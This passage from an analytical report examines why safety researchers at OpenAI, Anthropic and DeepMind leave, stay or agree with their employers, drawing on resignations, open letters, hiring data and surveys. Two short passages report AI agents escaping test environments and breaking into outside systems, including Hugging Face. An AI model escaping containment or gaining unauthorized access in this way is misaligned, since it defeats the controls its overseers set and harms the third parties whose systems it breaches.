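Campbell explained her departure in court in May 2026 as a witness called by Musk's lawyers. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she testified that members of the closed teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She had also worried that the board members who arrived after November 2023 had less safety experience than their predecessors. She left partly because of her doubts about the company and partly because her job had lost its purpose.

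Closing a team can therefore filter staff even if the company never asks for their opinions. Those who care most about the work leave to do it elsewhere, while more flexible staff accept other roles. If the most committed staff are also the most critical of the company, opinion inside it will shift towards its leaders' views.

The transfers may also have changed some people's minds. A sceptic among 20 people who share the same worry has colleagues to test arguments with and a manager who can take them to senior management, but loses both after moving to a product team. If some people changed their minds as a result, that would be socialization caused by a reorganization. No one has published evidence either way. The transfers also make later counts harder, because outsiders can no longer identify safety staff by team name.

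### Rebuilding and later exits

OpenAI continued working on safety after 2024. It set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to the company's board in August. It also kept the Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, although it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July.

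OpenAI's workforce also grew from about 770 in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete. Even if nobody had left, the original employees would have made up only 45% of the total. For the company as a whole, the views of recruits probably mattered more than the views of leavers. Whether this was also true of the safety staff depends on how many OpenAI hired, and there is no later count comparable to Kokotajlo's.

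More people left in 2026, for varied reasons. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that a company with records of people's most private conversations would come under pressure to exploit them, though she did not object to all advertising. Her case differs from Kokotajlo's because her complaint was about OpenAI's business model rather than a catastrophe caused by AGI. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in the same week.

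Achiam left in July. According to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, he interrupted Musk's 2018 farewell speech to OpenAI's staff to call Musk's plans for AGI unsafe. Musk called him a jackass, and colleagues gave him a trophy with a message to never stop being one "for safety". Achiam stayed for eight more years, so being outspoken did not by itself drive him out, although Musk was already leaving when they argued.

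In the same month, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under one executive, Mia Glaese. This was the second such merger in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now oversee separate areas such as biological and cyber risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). They differ on whether this still amounts to a team, but nobody appears to have lost a job.

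David Robinson's resignation in October is better evidence about the people who stayed in 2024. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he was there throughout the 2024 departures, and he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told the radio presenter Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's culture was broken. OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

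Robinson may have had these doubts in 2024 and kept them to himself, or formed them later as the models became more capable. Either way, he stayed through the departures but was not a permanent supporter.

Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluation group that the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He considered talking to METR part of his job.

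Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The three researchers feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, the firings removed three critics and discouraged others from speaking up, and both effects will make agreement at OpenAI look greater. But the dispute shows that OpenAI still employed safety staff who were willing to challenge it, two years after the departures that had supposedly left it without any.

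### The stayers' missing views

All this evidence is about people who left. No public record shows what the 16 who stayed thought of OpenAI's strategy before or after the departures. The letter that most employees signed in November 2023 was about who should run the company, so someone could have signed it while doubting the safeguards.

Goldman's interview mentions Kokotajlo's friends who stayed, but not why they stayed. They may have thought he was wrong, or agreed with him but hoped to do more good from inside, or had too much money at stake to resign. OpenAI could answer part of the question if it kept exit interviews and staff surveys from 2023 and 2024 and let an outside researcher compare them. But the surveys would help only if employees had trusted the company enough to answer honestly while it was threatening to take shares from those who left.

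## Movement between labs and departures from Anthropic

Several people who left OpenAI in 2024 joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. People who fit badly at one lab can join or found another that suits them better. Staff views may then become more similar within each lab and more different between labs, even if nobody changes their mind.

### A lab founded by leavers

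Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had led safety and policy there. They were reportedly concerned that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible lab ever since (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). This gave worried applicants a reason to prefer Anthropic and gave doubters still at OpenAI another lab to move to.

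Suppose a lab has 60 safety researchers, half of whom think it is moving too fast, and 20 of those 30 leave to found a rival. Now 10 of the 40 who remain (25%) think the old lab is moving too fast, while everyone at the new lab thinks so. Opinion among the 60 is still evenly split. But the chance that two randomly chosen colleagues disagree, which was 51% before the departures, is now 38% at the old lab and zero at the new one.

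All 20 founders in this example still want to build frontier AI. A researcher who thinks nobody should build it fits neither lab and can act on that view only by leaving the industry. Movement between labs could therefore sort people by how much caution they want, while leaving every lab with staff who accept the basic strategy of building frontier AI.

### Where the 2024 leavers went

Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. John Schulman, Todor Markov and Jonathan Uesato also went there. Ilya Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

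Others stopped working for AI developers. Daniel Kokotajlo started a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI, and Miles Brundage started one that promotes independent audits of frontier labs. Cullen O'Keefe joined a legal research institute. Leopold Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

Leike and Kokotajlo fit the sorting pattern well, since Leike moved to a lab that claimed to put safety first and Kokotajlo left the industry altogether. But people who leave the industry don't always reject its strategy. Brundage encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner wants American labs to win the AI race.

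Some moves were also temporary. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's work on safety systems until late 2024, co-founded the same start-up but announced in summer 2026 that she was leaving. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. If she did return, anyone who counted her among the safety leaders OpenAI lost in 2024 would have to revise the count.

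When leavers join an existing lab instead of founding one, they don't necessarily widen the difference in caution between the two labs. Suppose 100 people at one lab average 40 on a 100-point scale of caution, and 50 people at another average 80. If ten people who score 60 move from the first lab to the second, they lower the average at both, because they are more cautious than the first lab's average but less cautious than the second's. The gap between the labs shrinks from 40 points to 39. If the ten movers score 90, the gap grows to 47. Nobody has measured where people like Leike would fall on such a scale.

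### How often people move

The best-known figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers partly to help its portfolio companies recruit. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the equivalent ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1.

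SignalFire used public, self-reported LinkedIn profiles and did not separate safety staff from other employees. It also did not say whether its ratios adjust for the size of each lab. If they are simple counts of moves, and OpenAI had twice as many engineers as Anthropic, then an OpenAI engineer was only four times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

If Anthropic's safety staff stay as long as its other employees, these figures mean that 20% of an intake leaves. By the exit-term formula, those departures can raise agreement among the recruits by at most 20 percentage points. Even if every leaver were a doubter, at least 76% of the recruits would have had to agree on arrival for departures alone to bring agreement to 95%. At OpenAI, departures can raise agreement by at most 33 points.

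Two later estimates both rank Anthropic first in hires per departure, but their figures for it differ by a factor of eight. According to OODA Loop, newer SignalFire research found that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for every one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Zeki Data, a British firm, put the 2025 ratios for researchers and engineers at 22 for Anthropic, 5.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta.

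SignalFire's lower figure is hard to reconcile with its own retention data. A company that keeps 80% of its recruits for two years loses about 11% a year. If it hired 2.68 people for each one who left, it would grow by only about a fifth annually, and Anthropic has grown much faster than that. The next annual report, SignalFire (2026), has no new retention figures for individual labs, so it does not resolve the discrepancy.

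Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people at ten companies and uses public information from August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has no particular reputation for caution, so a wish for better safeguards probably doesn't explain most of these moves.

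Current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other reasons: cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to products. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. These researchers no longer fit because their employer had changed, as Schneider's model would predict, but they complained about scientific freedom rather than safety.

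Employers also spend heavily to keep staff from joining rivals. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra equity, to keep them from leaving for Sutskever's company. DeepMind reportedly pays some staff their normal salaries for six to 12 months after they leave if they don't join a rival during that time. This condition delays researchers who want to work at a more cautious lab, but not those who want to leave the industry.

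Growth probably affects agreement among Anthropic's staff more than departures do. Zeki estimates that its research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. At 152%, the people employed at the start of a year make up about 40% of the staff by the end, even if none of them leaves. Agreement therefore depends mainly on whom Anthropic attracts and hires, and on what happens to them afterwards.

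### When Anthropic dropped its pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in specified ways, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further, and pause if it could not do so in time. A later version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had reached the same capability level without equivalent protection.

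Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold;
- governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation;
- one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

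The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

The change offers a rough test of why Anthropic's staff agree with the company. If the pledge had persuaded doubters to join, some of them might have left when it disappeared. At Zeki's growth rate, only about a tenth of Anthropic's researchers and engineers in February 2026 could have been there when the pledge first appeared. The rest joined while it was in force. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the pledge had played "some role" in recruiting people worried about safety, although he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more.

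There is no clear evidence that employees left Anthropic over version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. About five weeks after the change, the blogger thezvi collected reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many outsiders were angry, but the Anthropic employees he quotes accepted the new policy, and he mentions no resignation over it.

Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the original policy, but he thought the new one was better. In his view, fixing precise thresholds years in advance had led to poor priorities. He also admitted that in 2023 and 2024 he and other employees had made the pledge sound much firmer than it turned out to be, and called this poor judgement. Sam Bowman, another employee, defended the change and said Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be.

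Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, once told a critic that anyone who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear could not have read Anthropic's policy. After the policy changed, he said he had claimed only that it was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He now thinks such policies are a less promising way to reduce risk, because governments are unlikely to turn them into law.

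Critics objected to the decision and to how Anthropic had used the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion website LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thought the company should still answer for breaking a promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that the company and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. Another critic said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that he had seen few specific examples.

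Karnofsky's part in the change fits Schneider's model poorly, because he was a newcomer who disagreed with an important policy, stayed, and helped to change it. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, more than a year after it made the pledge, and began pressing for a new policy the next month. He had helped to design such policies in 2023, but says he never thought it wise for one company to commit to pausing alone. He was hardly a typical recruit, however, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

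The employees who replied had stayed and gave reasons, which looks more like persuasion than attrition. But Thomas said he had been fairly open for some time about thinking a unilateral pause was unlikely, so the company may have moved towards his view more than he moved towards its. Money may also have made the change easier to accept. Habryka pointed out that some senior employees who had defended the pledge were worth tens of millions of dollars or more.

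Outsiders can judge part of the argument, since the political climate and the behaviour of rival labs are public. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the outside policy organization GovAI, considers honesty about constraints better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow. But it raises the concern that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it says the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react. Since people who don't work at Anthropic can accept part of its staff's argument, pressure from colleagues is less needed to explain why the staff accept it.

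The replies are still a poor sample of opinion at Anthropic. An employee who supported the change could defend it publicly with little risk, while one who objected had reason to keep quiet. Some objectors may also have left before the announcement. According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, and drafts close to the final version for at least three months before its release. American civil servants sometimes left when they expected a conflict, before a new leader had changed much.

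### Mrinank Sharma

Sharma's resignation fits that timing. He led Anthropic's safeguards research team and left on 9 February 2026, 15 days before the company announced the new policy, which ended the pledge. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* adds that he had joined in August 2023, a month before the pledge was made.

In a public letter, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and that staff at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. This sounds like disagreement with his employer, and he could have read the drafts. But his letter did not mention the pledge, many of his worries went well beyond AI, and he also hoped to study poetry.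 He may have left in protest or because he wanted a different life.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had done the same job at OpenAI. Because he was not on the safety staff, his departure does not reduce their number, but he is one of the few people to have publicly compared the two labs after working at both.

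The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon, 27, had spent three years at the two companies and considered Anthropic the more cautious. He thought its efforts were genuine and that people there understood the stakes, but he said neither company was acting responsibly. He said people at Anthropic believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves despite the danger. In his view, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

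Coxon objected to lab strategy itself. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify continuing. Leike had dealt with his complaint about OpenAI by moving to Anthropic. Coxon had already made that move, and another lab would not have solved the problem as he saw it, so he left the industry.

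He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which fits Schneider's expectation that people who quit usually do so early. He must have joined around May 2026, after the company dropped its pledge, so he had not joined under the old terms and then felt betrayed. An annual survey of Anthropic's staff could have missed him.

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left two months short of that, so he gave up his equity. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, a motive that sceptics often attribute to AI researchers who warn of disaster. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, but he criticized both companies. Someone with the same doubts and less urgency might have waited two months, so a jump in resignations just after equity vests could include people who had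 decided to leave earlier.

Publicity is a bad guide to the importance of a departure. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, compared with 6.1 million views for Leike's nearly identical post in 2024 and roughly 1 million in 48 hours for Sharma's. Leike and Sharma led safety teams, and their departures probably changed opinion among safety staff more than that of Coxon, a recent recruit on another team. But Coxon's post started a wider argument, in which two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

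### Google DeepMind and xAI

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced their resignations about a week after Coxon. Chughtai warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, and Engels thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years (Kanchwala, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, 2026). Engels had worked on DeepMind's AGI safety team (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, 2026), so his case is closer than Coxon's to the 2024 departures from OpenAI.

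Coxon's example may have encouraged the two to speak, or even to leave. They may also have been reacting to the same events as Coxon. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Either way, a cluster of resignations across several labs is less likely than the fourteen departures from OpenAI to reflect one employer's management.

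xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a weaker comparison. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, but he thanked Musk and did not present his departure as a protest. Many of xAI's other founders have also left, but turnover among a company's leaders is weak evidence about its safety staff.

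## Open letters and surveys of current staff

Most public information about dissent at the labs comes from people who left, but lab employees have also added more than 2,000 signatures to open letters since 2023, and researchers have surveyed or interviewed a few dozen employees. A signature shows only that someone was willing to support a particular text. It may show that the signer believes AI is dangerous without showing what they think of their lab's strategy or safeguards.

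### The letter almost everyone signed

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return and the board's resignation.

Some of that unity was fragile. Obsolete spoke to at least one signer who changed their mind after more information came out. Miles Brundage was among the earliest to sign and resigned 11 months later. Leopold Aschenbrenner refused to sign and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that employees had been under pressure to sign. He also said OpenAI later questioned him about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the crisis. Anyone who thought Altman might return had a reason to sign regardless of their views, because others would easily notice whether they had signed.

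Refusing to sign did not reliably show what an employee thought either. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. Anyone who judged by signatures alone would count him among Altman's opponents.

The total also provides almost no evidence about safety staff. Up to 70 employees did not sign, and only about 30 people at OpenAI worked on AGI safety. Although there is no sign that they did, all 30 could have refused to sign and the company would still have reached 91%.

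### Later letters and anonymous signers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the "right to warn". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Only five of the 13 still worked at either company. Four were at OpenAI and withheld their names. The fifth, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, said he had no particular warning about his current or former employers.

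Some people who worried about AGI disliked this letter. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, called the request about confidential information "obviously crazy". He thought granting it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, and that colleagues would stop including them in sensitive discussions. He also said lab leaders had always let employees worry about AGI in public. Two years later, Achiam signed a letter that said AI progress might get out of control, so his absence from the 2024 letter did not mean he was unconcerned.

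In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter about the Pentagon's use of AI rather than about AGI. The US Department of Defense wanted to use AI models without certain restrictions, and had threatened Anthropic for refusing. The signers urged their own companies also to refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* (2026), the letter had over 450 signatures when the article appeared, almost 400 of them from Google. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff that the company would set the same limits, so its employees were asking for something he had promised.

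The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026.

| Letter | Main request | Signers | Anonymous | Position of the employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Altman's return and the board's resignation | Over 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff | Not reported | The board had dismissed Altman, who returned within days |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | Freedom to raise concerns about risk | 13, including 5 current employees | 4 of the 5 current employees | OpenAI defended its record and Google declined to comment |
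| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refusal of the Pentagon's demands | Over 450 | About half | Altman promised the same limits |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | 1,134 on the first day, later over 1,300 | 24% on the first day | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The share of signers who withheld their names may indicate how risky employees think it is to sign. It was highest in 2024, when OpenAI had only just promised to release former employees from non-disparagement terms, and lowest when two employers had given their approval. The figures for July 2026 partly fit this pattern. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day it appeared. In it, 35% of signers from Google were anonymous, compared with 24% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. But Anthropic's chief executive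 had signed and OpenAI's had not, so approval from the top can't explain why anonymity was more common at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Some signers may have been more worried about how strangers online would react than about their managers.

### What the July 2026 signers asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that once AI systems do most AI research, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. They also wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

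The signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026).

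OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the statement, so signing it was not an act of dissent, at least at those two companies. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

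The statement's argument also fits lab strategy. If no company can usefully slow down alone, a careful lab can keep building while it waits for governments to act. Someone who thinks their lab should stop immediately could also sign, because they would prefer a coordinated slowdown to none.

The signers disagreed about a great deal. In comments published with the list, one Anthropic employee wrote that the pace of AI was not yet dangerous, while another called the industry's project "insane and suicidal". An OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead, and another thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development. A Google employee worried that the company was making a catastrophe more likely.

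Later events showed the same range of views. Jacob Coxon signed the same statement as Amodei, then resigned from Anthropic six weeks later because he thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai of DeepMind and David Robinson of OpenAI also signed, then resigned with public warnings. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October had signed too. But Drake Thomas, Sam Bowman and Evan Hubinger also signed, and all three had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. The statement is good evidence that people with very different opinions of their employers think AI could become dangerous, but it can't show how many of them hold each opinion.

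### Signing rates

The number of names grew from 1,134 on 28 July to more than 1,300 by early September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company had signed by the first evening. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives his figures:

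| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask searched the statement's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. A text search can also count mentions in job titles and comments, but this probably matters little, since akrolsmir's copy from the same day lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

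A bigger problem with the Google figure is that the headcount of 10,219 appears to cover only DeepMind, since Google as a whole employs far more people. But the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The true rate is therefore below 1.9% for DeepMind and much lower still for all of Google.

None of these rates is specific to safety staff. The signers include recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer, and the headcounts cover all employees. Suppose OpenAI had 200 safety staff. Trask's method would give a company-wide rate of 3.3% whether all 200 signed or none did. In the first case, 150 of the other employees (1.5%) would also have signed, and in the second, 3.4% of the other employees would have.

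Anthropic's higher signing rate could reflect a larger share of safety staff, so it also doesn't show that Anthropic's safety staff are more worried than OpenAI's. If half the safety staff and 1% of everyone else signed at every lab, safety staff shares of about 18% at Anthropic, 4.7% at OpenAI and 1.8% at DeepMind would produce the three rates in the table. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic could plausibly have the largest share, given its reputation for caution.

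Movement between labs may add to the difference. At least six of the 16 named people who had left OpenAI by August 2024 signed the statement. Five of them, Jan Leike, William Saunders, Todor Markov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Steven Bills, signed as Anthropic employees. They make up less than 1% of Anthropic's signatures, but they show how a worried employee who changes labs lowers the signing rate at the old lab and raises it at the new one.

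Who signed is more informative than what share of staff signed. The signatories included Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment; Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment; and many well-known researchers on their teams. Organizers seem to have focused on senior people, so the signatories are not a random sample. Still, their signatures make it hard to argue that those in charge of safety stay at the labs because they have stopped believing in the danger.

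The views of people who did not sign are harder to infer. About 96% of the employees in Trask's estimate had not signed on the first day, but many had probably not heard of the statement. Others may have thought it too weak, too strong or none of their business. Earlier in 2026, Axios described most people at the AI companies as "bullish" about steering the technology without serious harm. Someone with that view could still sign, because a person can expect things to go well and also want a way to slow development.

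### What OpenAI's leaders said after the departures

If attrition alone determined a lab's views, OpenAI should have sounded less worried about AI risk after losing about half of its AGI safety staff in 2024, and for a while it may have. OpenAI formally opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have been the first major binding AI safety law in the United States, and Altman was among those arguing that democracies must win the race against China.

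By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders sounded very different. In July, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development. OpenAI said that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace.

In September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, considered a real loss of control "entirely possible". Pachocki also co-wrote Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that month with Jack Clark of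 Anthropic and with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI.

The simple prediction therefore fails. Several things could have made OpenAI's leaders sound more worried even though so many worried employees had gone.

Events are the most obvious possible explanation. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said on a podcast that society might need time to prepare for such capabilities. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after the disclosure. Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause on 4 June, almost seven weeks before the disclosure, so the breach can't explain everything. But Anthropic was also responding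 to fast progress, including the discovery that AI was writing more than 80% of the company's code. People at several labs became more vocal in the same months, which also suggests a shared cause outside any one company.

New hires probably contributed to the change among OpenAI's staff. The company had about 1,700 employees in late 2024 and LinkedIn showed 10,473 in July 2026, so at least five in six of its current staff must have arrived since the departures. Ball is one of the new hires. Recruitment can't explain the change in Altman, who ran the company for almost the whole period.

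The leaders may also have had commercial and political reasons for these statements. A company that asks governments to restrain everybody gives up little until they do it. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against their public positions, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

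OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, which sets back a company in a race. But on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki published his warning, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. His warning is therefore better evidence that he fears the technology than that OpenAI will give up any of it. He may still have been sincere, since he thinks one company can achieve little by stopping alone.

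The best explanation for the leaders' greater fear seems to be that events persuaded them, with public positioning affecting how and when they expressed it. Attrition could still have had an effect, since OpenAI might have sounded alarmed sooner if the people who left in 2024 had stayed. The public statements of a few executives also may not reflect the views of its safety staff. The leaders changed their tone about danger and safeguards much more than about strategy. None of them said that OpenAI should leave the frontier, and the 2024 departures may have left fewer people inside to suggest it.

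### Surveys that separate lab staff from others

In a survey, people can answer direct questions about strategy anonymously. The few surveys that distinguish lab staff from other respondents are small, and none reports the views of safety staff at each lab.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had the highest response rate. Fifty-one of the 92 experts invited in the spring of 2023 replied (55%), including 25 people from the labs. Respondents rated 50 safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Lab staff gave an average rating of 1.54, people at think tanks and non-profits 1.36, and academics 1.16.

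Lab staff thus supported safety practices at least as strongly as outsiders did, a year before the departures from OpenAI. But many of the practices came from what the labs already did or planned, so lab staff were partly endorsing their own employers. The researchers also treated each rating as a separate observation, although one person could give 50 ratings, so the difference between the two groups looks more certain than it is.

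Lab staff were less enthusiastic about some practices that would slow a lab down or reduce its control. They rated pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities at 1.4, compared with 1.9 among the other respondents. They rated notifying a government before releasing a powerful model at 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. If these gaps are real, lab staff agreed with outsiders more about the danger than about who should be able to stop a lab. But neither gap was statistically significant, and some large gaps will appear by chance among 50 questions. Lab staff were also more willing than outsiders to let rival labs scrutinize each other, which a simple wish to avoid interference wouldn't explain.

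Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited (14%) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did. This partly supports the homogeneity hypothesis as applied to opinions, although it relies on participants' perceptions of their colleagues.

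Participants explained the divide in several of the ways listed in this report's opening table. Some said that "deep believers" leave universities for the labs, which is attraction. One former lab researcher thought that people inside had watched the technology improve and the sceptics' predictions fail, which is access to evidence. A current lab researcher said that leaders raised the risks themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them, which could persuade people, socialize them, or both.

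Part of the divide may come from academics keeping quiet about worries that lab staff can voice freely. One participant said that academics avoided the subject because they feared losing funding, and another said that raising it could make academics look like cranks.

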